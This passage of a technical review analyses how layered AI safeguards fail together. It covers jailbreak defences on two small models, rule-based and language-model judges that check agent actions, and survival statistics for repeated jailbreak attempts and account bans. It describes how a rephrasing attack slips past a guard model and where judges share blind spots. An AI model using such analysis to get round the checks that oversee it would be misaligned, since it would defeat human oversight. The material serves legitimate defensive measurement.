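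The layers are still far from independent, so multiplying their miss rates is wrong. The control shows only that the correlation in this experiment can't be attributed to any particular combination of layers. Most of the correlation appears to come from differences in difficulty between requests, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. When the researchers held constant how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average phi fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

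On Llama 2, the same adjustment reduced the figure by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. These results are less reliable because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. The three control comparisons gave 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, the researchers had only the 0.504, and no pair exceeded it, so the experiment seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run added the other two values, which showed that the control was too uncertain to support any conclusion. Anyone who repeats this kind of experiment needs more than two runs.

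Low correlations can be just as misleading, because two defences can have a low phi and still miss the same requests. The six pairs that include the guard model have a phi between 0.014 and 0.110. The guard model misses 3% of attempts and the likelihood filter misses 72%, so the phi for that pair can't exceed 0.11, and the measured value is 0.110. Nearly every request that got past the guard model therefore got past the likelihood filter too, so the filter added almost no protection to the guard model.

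To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts from their searches through every layer. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts, so both gave the same results as no protection. The phi is therefore not evidence of a meaningful shared blind spot. They noticed this because they had also run the prompts through the bare model, and they recommend that everyone who compares layers do the same.

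That comparison is useful even for a layer that blocks many prompts. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but phi between its results and those of the bare model was 0.965. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed against the bare model anyway. The 64% block rate therefore mostly reflected how many ineffective prompts the search had produced, rather than strong protection from the probe.

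### The guard model under a second attack

So far, the guard model seems to be the only layer worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the layers with a different method, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rephrases the request. This method tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the original search.

| Protection | Original search | Rephrasing by a language model |
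|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |

With so few tries, the new attack did much worse than the original search against every layer except the guard model, where its success rate was six times as high. The guard model classified the original search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, but the language model often produced wording that looked harmless. The new attack's success rate against the guard model was 0.19, barely below the 0.22 it reached with no protection.

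The guard model is still useful against somebody who tries both methods. At least one method succeeded in 64 of the 300 attempts on the guard model, or 21%, compared with 76% for the bare model. But a developer who had tested only with the original search would have expected 3%. Any estimate for the whole stack that used the 3% would have been too low by about the same factor, even with a perfect formula for combining the rates.

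The likelihood filter's miss rate depends even more on the attacker. The filter stopped every prompt that contained a well-known string of gibberish, but none of the fluent prompts from the original search. A miss rate is therefore specific to a combination of layer, attacker and protected model.

### Do correlations matter if the attacker is intelligent?

Some critics think it is pointless to study correlations between safeguards. They argue that a low correlation in a test offers no reassurance, because an intelligent attacker can make safeguards fail together even if they would normally fail separately. Yang's warning that his results don't describe the worst case reflects the same concern.

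The experiment partly supports the critics. If an attacker can always make the layers fail together, a stack should be no better than its strongest layer. This held for the four pairs on Vicuna and the six layers on Llama 2. The six layers on Vicuna did seven points better than the best single layer, though a more thorough search might have closed that gap. But most of the layers blocked hardly any of the attacks the search produced, so the attacker had little to coordinate. Several layers that each stopped a good share of attacks would have tested the critics' claim better.

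The guard model's results support the critics more strongly. A different attacker got past the guard model six times as often, which no correlation from the original search could have predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed accept this point and advise treating a result from a weak attacker as an upper bound on the layers' diversity.

However, how easily an attacker can make layers fail together depends on what the layers share. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites and are meant to keep the service going as long as one of them works. If each server has its own strong password, an attacker has to do about 13 times the work to break into all of them. If they all have the same software flaw, the same attacker can break into all 13 with hardly more effort than breaking into one. Intelligent attackers therefore make it worthwhile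 to look for shared weaknesses, even if the correlation from one test can't be used to predict how often the next attacker will succeed.

Luo (2026) reports more favourable evidence for layering in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which tested 19 attacks against 15 defences. Well-chosen combinations improved safety substantially and barely reduced the model's usefulness. Luo's attackers could see only the model's answers and had a limited number of queries. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search also had access to the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, and could check prompts an unlimited number of times against the layers that needed less computation. This may explain much of the difference, although the two studies also tested different defences. A company whose users can only send messages to a model faces attackers more like Luo's, unless the attackers can obtain similar safeguards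 and practise on them.

The correlations in this experiment were of little use for choosing layers, because no pair stood out clearly from the control. Simpler measurements were more informative. Running the same prompts through the bare model showed which layers did nothing, a second attack exposed the guard model's weakness, and running harmless requests through the full stack showed how many it refused.

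### How far the results reach

Both models have about seven billion parameters and are three years old, so they are far smaller and weaker than the models companies now protect with such stacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't claim that the pattern holds for larger models or for companies' own safeguards. They also tested only single prompts, but a real attacker can spread a request over a long conversation, and a company can ban the account halfway through. Each of the two attack methods followed a fixed procedure, whereas a person could switch between them or invent a third.

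The method also stops working when the safeguards are good, because too few attacks succeed to show which estimate is best. In 300 attempts on Vicuna, seven attacks got past the full stack of seven layers. The estimate from request overlap was five, and nine attacks got past the guard model alone. On Llama 2, no attack got past the full stack.

Dependence between layers is harder to detect when the layers are stronger. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attempts. In 300 attempts, we should expect 0.03 joint misses if the layers are independent and 0.33 if their misses have a correlation (phi) of 0.1. The tester will probably see none in either case, although the correlated stack lets through 11 times as many attempts. With 10,000 attempts, the expected numbers would be 1 and 11, which the tester could tell apart. But in this experiment each attempt by the original search tried about 720 prompts,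 so 10,000 attempts would take more than seven million prompts.

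## Rules and AI judges that check an agent's actions

All seven layers in the jailbreak experiment protected the same chat model, and the attacker adapted to them. Yang instead studied software that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. A single command can delete a company's database or publish a password, so developers often use several such checks. Yang tested these checks on a fixed list of actions, with no adaptive attacker.

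### The actions and the checks

The list has 1,119 actions, of which 560 are dangerous enough that a check should block them. A layer's miss rate is the share of these 560 that it lets through.

One layer is a set of 174 hand-written rules that each check the text of the action for a pattern. The other four are judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and give a verdict. Three are Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The five layers are redundant because any one of them can stop an action by itself.

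The actions come from three collections, all from the project that developed the rules. The developers used the first collection, of 300 actions, to tune the rules. They then wrote a second collection of 630 actions, but added a new rule whenever one of these actions exposed a gap. The third has 189 actions involving cloud services, user identities and software deployment, which the rules were not designed for.

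Each action has a human-written description. Yang hid these from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions contain a word that gives the answer away. When Yang showed the descriptions to another judge, DeepSeek, the number of dangerous cloud actions it missed fell from seven to zero.

A layer could also send an action to a person for review. No reviewers took part in the study, so Yang calculated every result twice, counting review once as a catch and once as a miss. In the figures below, review counts as a catch unless otherwise noted.

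### Two pairs compared

| Pair | Misses of each layer | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 |

Together, the rules and Opus miss 1.3% of the dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% estimated by multiplying their individual miss rates. Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so the same calculation gives 1.1% for them, but together they miss 5.2%. The correlation between their misses (phi) is 0.43.

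A developer who already uses Opus would therefore do better to add the rules than Haiku. Opus alone lets through 59 dangerous actions. Adding Haiku reduces this to 29, while adding the rules instead reduces it to 7, even though the rules are less accurate than Haiku.

### Counting layers

Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would give the measured joint miss rate if each had the stack's typical miss rate. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product:

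n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, the joint miss rate is 29/560 = 0.0518, and g is 59/560 = 0.1054 because the two rates are equal:

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 2.961 / 2.250 = 1.32

The two judges together are equivalent to 1.32 independent judges. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and n is 2.06. An n above 2 means the pair failed together less often than two independent layers would, though here the difference is slight.

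One might expect n to be 1 when two layers overlap completely, but this is true only if their miss rates are equal. With complete overlap, the joint miss rate is the smaller of the two rates. If the rates differ, the smaller one is below the geometric mean, so n is above 1. The lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, is

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so it hardly matters for these pairs. It matters a great deal for a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that Yang also tested, which misses 85.7% of the dangerous actions. When this list is paired with one of the judges, the floor is between 1.83 and 1.88, so the pair would appear to be worth nearly two layers even if the list added nothing. The measured values of 1.91 to 1.97 are therefore little evidence of independence.

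### Judges overlap, rules and judges mostly don't

The table gives the results for larger groups of layers, counting review as a miss.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 2 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 2 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 3 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 4 |
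| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 5 |

If review counts as a catch, the range is 1.21 to 1.57 for two judges and 1.80 to 2.13 for the rules and a judge. The figure of 2.77 for all five layers is very uncertain because it is based on only two joint misses.

This pattern was more stable than the miss rates. In the main experiment, Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, it missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. Yang had requested Opus 5 throughout the main experiment, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name in a log entry. With fixed versions of all three Anthropic models and review counted as a miss, pairs of judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while the rules combined with one judge were worth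 1.88 to 2.18.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang paired DeepSeek with each of the four main judges. If review counts as a miss, the pairs were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Anthropic judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports a similar overlap among nine language models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average phi between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

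Kohli converts the average phi into a number of independent votes:

votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many such judges vote. The 2.18 is not comparable to Yang's 1.32, because it measures how much a vote gains from extra judges, while Yang's figure measures how often every layer misses. But both studies found that judges from different companies tend to make mistakes on the same items.

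It is less clear why the judges' misses overlap. Some of the overlap comes from actions that are hard for every judge, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other layers' errors are used to measure difficulty and on how review is counted. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent voters. A finer measure raised this to 13.5%. These shares may be low because the items that are hard for language models are not the ones people disagree about.

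Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, get past several judges at once. They got past both judges in a pair less often than plain commands did. But no pair missed more than three of the same disguised commands, so this is weak evidence.

### Why independence is still unproven

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the study was too small to exclude one. For the rules and Opus, seven joint misses in 560 are compatible with a true joint miss rate between 0.5% and 2.6%. The upper end is nearly twice the estimate from multiplying their individual miss rates.

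To test for independence directly, Yang used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also miss, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules catch. If the layers are independent, the ratio is 1. To pass, a pair's 90% interval for the ratio had to lie between 0.5 and 2. Yang set this limit after an earlier round of results but before the Anthropic judges' final verdicts came in. After correction for multiple tests, no pair passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

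A looser test required only that phi be below 0.30. All four pairings of the rules with a judge passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which has an odds ratio of 8.5 and is clearly not independent. Yang therefore discarded this test.

Pooling the data also makes the rules and the judges look more independent of each other than they do within each collection. Across all 560 dangerous actions, the odds ratios for the rules and each judge range from 0.72 to 2.19. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, all four ratios were above 1, from 1.74 to 3.96, though none was statistically significant. The rules did worst on the cloud actions, while every judge did better there than overall, so pooling hides some of the overlap within collections.

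Yang's results were weaker on another team's benchmark of risky computer scripts. Every layer missed most of the 558 scripts that all the judges assessed. Counting review as a miss, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, pairing the rules with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Pairing a judge with the rules was therefore still better than pairing it with another judge, but multiplying the miss rates would have given the wrong combined rate.

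### What a layer adds

Suppose a developer already uses the three Anthropic judges, which together miss 32 of the 560 dangerous actions if review counts as a miss. The developer can add one more layer, either GPT-5.5 or the rules. The rules catch 28 of the 32 remaining actions, while GPT-5.5 catches only 13, even though GPT-5.5 has a lower miss rate on its own (9.8% against 13.9%).

Yang repeated this comparison for each of the four possible sets of three judges and added up the results. The rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had let through, and a fourth judge caught 22. (An action counts more than once if several sets of judges miss it.) The crude list of 50 patterns caught nine, though it misses 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself.

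Making a layer more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. Yang added a pack of extra rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But with or without the pack, the rules caught the same 86 actions that the judges had missed. On the cloud collection, the pack caught 15 additional dangerous actions, all of which the four judges already caught. The pack would still help a developer who used the rules alone. Other packs might do better, since this result covers only one pack and fewer than 20 actions, but it shows that a layer's own miss rate doesn't reliably predict its contribution to the stack.

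The number of equivalent layers can also mislead. On the cloud actions, the pack lowered it from 1.96 to 1.71 for the rules and GPT-5.5, though the pair still had seven joint misses. Because the rules now miss fewer actions by themselves, the same seven joint misses look like a greater overlap. A developer who chose the pair with the highest number would have rejected the pack, even though it improved the rules and left the pair's joint miss rate unchanged.

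Independence has little value if a layer catches too few attempts. The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous cloud actions (52.9%), compared with about 6% in each of the other two collections, which the developers had used to improve the rules. If rules with that miss rate fail independently of a judge that misses 10.5%, the joint miss rate is 0.529 × 0.105 = 5.6%. The joint miss rate for Haiku and Opus is slightly lower, at 5.2%, even though their failures are correlated.

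The rules actually contributed even less on the cloud actions. If review counts as a catch, each judge missed between one and four of the 87 dangerous actions, and the rules caught only two of their nine misses in total.

### Does human review count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, far more than any other layer. Sonnet, for example, sent 12, and the rules sent three. Counting review as a catch therefore changes GPT-5.5's results much more than the others'. Yang lists five conclusions that it reversed, each time in GPT-5.5's favour.

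| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and another judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 adds to the three Anthropic judges | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

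Not all of these comparisons reverse. GPT-5.5 is still the most accurate judge when review counts as a miss, but its lead over Opus shrinks from nine percentage points to one. How review is counted can still change a developer's decision. If review counts as a catch, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Anthropic judges stops 21 more actions and adding the rules stops 22, so the two options look about equally good. If review counts as a miss, adding GPT-5.5 stops 13 more and adding the rules stops 28.

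The correct figure depends on the reviewers. If they wrongly approve a share h of the dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 sends them, the miss rate for GPT-5.5 and the reviewers together is

(8 + 47 × h) / 560

where 8 is the number of dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 lets through without review. Perfect reviewers give 1.4%, and reviewers who approve everything give 9.8%. If they wrongly approve a fifth, the rate is 3.1%. Counting every review as a catch assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and under that assumption a judge could reach a miss rate of zero by sending them everything.

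*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots. Patil simulated four of them against 716 attacks. The four layers blocked 29.3% of the attacks, and either flagged or blocked 72.9%. Patil considers the 72.9% figure more relevant because a flag would trigger further checks by other models and by people. But the simulation left out these checks, so it can't show how many of the flagged attacks they would stop.

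### A shortcut for correlated layers

Patil also proposes a formula for correcting the product estimate when layers are correlated:

combined rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

The correlation factor ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for complete correlation. In Patil's example, an attack has to get past four layers with assumed miss rates of 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. Their product is 0.00045, or 0.045%.

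Patil calls the formula a heuristic and doesn't define the worst layer. The obvious reading is the layer with the highest miss rate, 0.30, in which case the formula gives 0.30 when ρ is 1. That is six times the highest possible joint miss rate, 0.05, which is the best layer's own rate and occurs when the layers' misses overlap completely.

The published results don't follow from the formula either.

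| ρ | Published result | Formula, worst layer 0.30 | Formula, worst layer stops nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 9.9% |

The published figures in the first two rows are higher than the formula gives even if the worst layer stops nothing, so no miss rate for that layer can reproduce them.

Multiplying all four miss rates may also understate the risk, because Patil bases the human reviewers' miss rate of 0.05 on cases that reach them with a flag. If reviewers see only flagged conversations, they can't stop an attack that none of the other three layers flags. Even if the layers are independent, all three fail to flag an attack with probability 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.009, twenty times the product for all four.

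Yang's data allow a fairer test of the formula, though neither Yang nor Patil made this comparison. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so it doesn't matter which of them is the worst layer. Patil doesn't say how to measure ρ, but uses the same letter elsewhere for the correlation between two layers' failures, so phi is the natural choice. With ρ at 0.43, the formula gives

0.0111^0.57 × 0.1054^0.43 = 0.029

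The formula gives 2.9%, or about 16 of the 560 actions. The judges actually missed 29 together, or 5.2%. The formula's estimate is closer than the product estimate of 1.1%, but still too low by nearly half. A ρ of 0.68 would give the correct rate.

The error isn't peculiar to these two judges. For two layers with the same miss rate p, the phi identity can be written as

joint = (1 − phi) × p² + phi × p

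This is a weighted average of p², the rate under independence, and p, the rate under complete overlap. Patil's formula instead takes a weighted geometric mean, which is always lower when the two numbers differ. The gap is proportionally larger for better layers. If both layers miss 1% of attempts and phi is 0.43, the true joint rate is 0.44%, but the formula gives 0.07%, about a sixth of that.

The simulation gives reason to doubt Patil's expectation that correlations between the layers will be low. On 416 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, a filter that analyses meaning flagged 295. An anomaly detector flagged 70, only one of which the filter had missed. Patil expects low correlations because the layers borrow their methods from different fields, such as network security and the study of immune systems. But several of the detector's measurements are calculated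 from the filter's scores, so when the filter scores a request as harmless, the detector will often class it as normal too.

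## Attacks that continue over many attempts: competing risks

In Yang's study, each check evaluated a dangerous action once. People who want to misuse an AI system can keep trying after a refusal until they succeed, they give up or the company closes their account. Protection against them depends on how long a safeguard keeps blocking repeated attempts, as well as on its miss rate for a single attempt.

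### Ten attempts at each harmful task

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measured how long AI agents resist repeated attacks. The study used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 cases. An automated attacker built from language models made up to ten attempts at each case and stopped at the first success. Each attempt followed a new plan in a conversation of up to ten turns, and succeeded only if the agent completed every step of the plan.

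Another language model judged whether the agent had completed a step. People checked 260 of its verdicts and found that it rarely reported a success that had not happened (precision 0.99) but missed a few that had (recall 0.94).

| Agent's model | Score, single prompt | Score, up to 5 attempts | Score, up to 10 attempts | Cases with a success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
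| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

The score shows how much of a harmful task the agent carried out, as a percentage of the points available from hand-written checks. Talokar and colleagues used the best attempt at each case, so more attempts can't lower the score. The rise from a single prompt to ten attempts therefore comes from both the conversations and the choice of the best of ten. Extra attempts alone don't guarantee a higher score than a single prompt, though. All five agents scored lower against X-Teaming, an earlier attack program designed for chatbots, than with a single prompt, even though X-Teaming had up to five attempts.

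### Survival, discovery and hazard

Talokar and colleagues used survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to describe when the successes came. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here "time" is the number of attempts, and the survival function gives the probability that an agent has resisted every attempt so far. The discovery function, which is 1 minus the survival function, gives the probability that at least one attempt has succeeded. For GPT-5.1 in English, the discovery function reaches 0.44 at the tenth attempt.

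The hazard is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Suppose attacks succeed in 20 of 100 cases on the first attempt and in 8 of the remaining 80 on the second. The hazard is 0.20 on the first attempt and 0.10 on the second, so survival after two attempts is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to estimate survival from data, multiplies the surviving shares in this way. It can also handle censored cases, which leave the study before an attack succeeds.

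Attacks on two agents can reach the same final success rate at different speeds. Talokar and colleagues therefore add up the ten values of the discovery function and call the result restricted mean jailbreak discovery. If an attacker breaks half the cases on the first attempt and no more after that, the sum is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the attacker breaks the same half only on the tenth attempt, the sum is 0.5.

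The hazard model compares attacks in different languages. For each task, it multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for the language:

hazard for task i at attempt s = baseline for task i at attempt s × language factor

Each task has its own baseline, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the comparison between languages. A language factor, or hazard ratio, of 1 means that attacks succeed as readily as in English. Talokar and colleagues estimated 18 such ratios, for six languages on three models, and 13 of the 95% intervals included 1. In the other five, Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Earlier studies had found chatbots easier to misuse in languages with little training data, but these agents showed no such pattern.

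### From one attempt to many

If a safeguard misses each attempt independently with probability p, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so even a rare miss becomes likely over a long series. For example, someone who tries 700 times is more likely than not to get past a safeguard that misses one attempt in a thousand.

Measured series often level off sooner than the formula predicts. Topol (2026, *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*) sent 60 harmful prompts to three small models, repeating each prompt word for word up to ten times. One model, Phi-3 Mini, resisted 57% of the prompts through five tries and 48% through ten. If the hazard had stayed constant, it would have resisted 0.57², or 32%, through ten. Instead, the average hazard fell from about 11% per try in the first five tries to about 3% in the last five.

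Topol suggests that the early tries are a critical window in which the model's guardrails weaken. But if each try starts a new conversation, as the procedure seems to intend, the model has no memory of earlier tries that could weaken its guardrails. The hazard may fall only because the easy prompts succeed first, leaving the harder ones. If 54% of the prompts have the same 27% chance of working on every try and the rest never work, survival is 0.57 after five tries and 0.48 after ten, which matches Topol's measurements. These two measurements are compatible with this explanation but can't prove it. If it is correct, only 54% of the prompts would succeed even after a thousand tries.

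Grading errors also accumulate in such studies, because each series ends at the first answer graded harmful. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors were independent, about 10% of prompts would appear to succeed within ten tries even if every answer were safe. That matches the success rate Topol reports for the second model, Llama 3.2, and exceeds the 7% for the third, Qwen 3. The grader in this study disagreed with human labels on 17% of 749 test cases, so only the much higher rate for Phi-3 Mini is clearly more than grading error.

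Differences in difficulty also limit what an attacker gains by changing languages. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 44% to 53% of cases, depending on the language. An attacker who tried all seven languages would succeed in 99% of cases if success in each language were independent, but Talokar and colleagues measured 77%.

The formula also covers only the first success. That is enough if one success does all the harm, but many attackers can reuse what worked. Suppose each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of success until one succeeds. The probability of at least one success is 63%, as with the 100 independent accounts earlier. If later attempts also have a 1% chance, the expected number of successes is 1. But if the weakness stays open and every later attempt succeeds, the expected number is 37.

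The 37 expected successes are the sum, over the 100 attempts, of the probability that the attacker has found the weakness by then. Talokar and colleagues' restricted mean is the same kind of sum, so it also gives the expected number of successes for an attacker who can repeat the first one at will. If a company closed the weakness after ten successful uses, the expected number would fall from 37 to 6, but the chance of at least one success would still be 63%. Quick repairs can prevent much of the harm even if they don't prevent the first failure.

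### When a series can end in several ways

Talokar and colleagues recorded one kind of event, the first success, and nothing else could end a series before the tenth attempt. In practice, an attacker may succeed through any of several failure modes, or the company may ban the account first. Statisticians call these competing risks because the first event to happen prevents or replaces the others, just as a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer.

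Treating a ban as censoring, as if the account had dropped out of the study, overestimates how often misuse succeeds. Suppose 100 abusive accounts start on the same day. The company bans 20 on day one, before any has succeeded, and 8 of the other 80 succeed on day two. Misuse has succeeded on 8% of the accounts, but the Kaplan–Meier estimator, with the bans treated as censoring, gives 8/80, or 10%. It assumes that the 20 banned accounts would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest, which adds two successes that never happened. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (2026) is about this error.

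The 10% is an estimate of how much misuse there would be without bans, and it is right only if the banned accounts were no more dangerous than the others. They may well have been more dangerous, since a company is likely to notice the most active attackers first. The ten-attempt limit in Talokar and colleagues' study doesn't cause this problem because it is the same for every case.

A 1978 paper by the statistician Ross Prentice and colleagues set out the usual alternative, which is to work only with quantities that the data can show. The first is the cause-specific hazard, h_k(t), the chance that event k ends the series at step t, given that nothing has ended it before. The second is overall survival, S(t), the probability that no event of any kind has happened by step t:

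S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − sum of all the hazards at t)

Survival and hazard together give the cumulative incidence, F_k(t), the probability that event k has happened first by step t:

F_k(t) = sum over steps s from 1 to t of S(s − 1) × h_k(s)

Each term is the chance that the series is still running, multiplied by the chance that event k ends it at that step. For the 100 accounts, survival after day one is 0.80 and the hazard of misuse on day two is 0.10, so the cumulative incidence of misuse is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, the correct figure. Estimating the hazards from counts like these gives the Aalen–Johansen estimator.

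At any time, a series has either ended through exactly one event or is still running, so survival and all the cumulative incidences add up to 1. The probability that a series has ended through any of several failure modes is exactly the sum of their incidences, because no series is counted twice. The Reactor Safety Study adds the frequencies of different accident paths for the same reason. Separate Kaplan–Meier figures for each mode can't be added this way, and their sum can exceed 1.

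### Thirty days, two weaknesses and a ban

In this invented example, an abusive account can succeed through failure mode A, with a hazard of 0.02 per day, or through mode B, with a hazard of 0.01 per day. The company bans accounts at a rate of 0.07 per day. All three hazards are constant and act continuously, so the total hazard is 0.10 per day, and the probability that an account has neither succeeded nor been banned after t days is e^(−0.10t).

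An analyst who looks at one mode at a time and ignores the other events gets, over 30 days,

A alone: 1 − e^(−0.02 × 30) = 0.451

B alone: 1 − e^(−0.01 × 30) = 0.259

These add up to 0.710, which suggests that misuse succeeds on most accounts. To get the correct figure, we have to weight each day's risk by the chance that the account is still active. For an account that starts a day active, the chance that A ends the series that day is 0.0190, slightly less than 0.02 because the series may already have ended earlier in the day. About 90% of accounts reach the second day and 82% the third, so the cumulative incidence of A is

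0.0190 + 0.0172 + 0.0156 + … + 0.0010 = 0.190

With constant hazards there is a shortcut, in which h is the total hazard:

F_A(t) = (h_A / h) × (1 − e^(−ht)) = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−3)) = 0.190

The same formula gives 0.095 for B. Misuse therefore succeeds on 28.5% of accounts, well under half of the 71% from the separate figures.

| State after 30 days | Each event alone | All three competing | A repaired, other hazards unchanged |
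|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through A | 0.451 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Misuse through B | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.114 |
| Banned before any success | 0.878 | 0.665 | 0.796 |
| Still running | – | 0.050 | 0.091 |
| Total | – | 1 | 1 |

The sum of 0.710 is too high for two reasons. First, it counts attackers who would have succeeded through both A and B twice. Without this double counting, the chance of success through A or B would be 1 − e^(−0.03 × 30) = 0.593 if there were no bans. Second, the sum ignores bans, which reduce the chance from 0.593 to 0.285. *ATLAS* (2026), which applies the method to causes of death, also warns against reading figures for one cause at a time as cumulative incidences.

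Bans also keep the probability of misuse from approaching 1 as an attacker persists. They cap it at misuse's share of the total hazard, 0.03/0.10, or 30%. Half of that misuse happens in the first week, so a process that takes weeks to ban anyone would miss most of its chance to prevent misuse. Doubling the ban rate to 0.14 would lower 30-day misuse from 0.285 to 0.175, and halving it would raise 30-day misuse to 0.396. The fault tree for OpenAI's safeguards leaves out this effect because it covers only a single attempt.

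A hazard ratio can hide the same effect. Suppose attackers succeed equally often per day in English and Telugu, but the company takes twice as long to ban accounts that use Telugu. The hazard ratio for misuse is 1, yet misuse succeeds on 39.6% of the Telugu accounts and 28.5% of the English ones. In 1999, Fine and Gray proposed a regression that models cumulative incidence directly, so it would show this difference. It would not show whether weaker refusals or slower bans caused the difference, so an analyst needs the separate hazards as well.

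### Predicting what a repair will do

If the company repairs A and the other hazards stay the same, misuse through B rises from 0.095 to 0.114. B is no weaker than before, but some of the attackers who would have succeeded through A now stay active long enough to succeed through B. Total misuse therefore falls by 0.171, slightly less than the 0.190 that A had contributed.

The company can't test the assumption that the other hazards stay the same, because the records show only each account's first event and its date. If an attacker succeeded through A on day five, nobody knows when, or whether, the same attacker would have succeeded through B.

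The same records are compatible with different answers to that question. If the people who succeed through A are skilled and would each find B soon after A closed, misuse would stay near 0.285 after the repair. If they know only that one method and would never succeed through B, misuse would fall to 0.095. The figure of 0.114 lies between these limits and follows from assuming that attackers who succeed through A are no better or worse at B than anyone else.

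More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. In 1975, the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that a model with independent event times can reproduce any set of such records, even if the true times depend on one another. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) states that independence rarely holds. The records alone therefore support only a range of forecasts, from 0.095 to 0.285, and even this range assumes that the repair doesn't affect the accounts that never used A.

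A company's records may also miss successful attacks. An account that obtained harmful answers without raising an alarm counts as still active, or as banned if the company later closes it for another reason. Red-team tests avoid this problem because the attackers know when they have succeeded.

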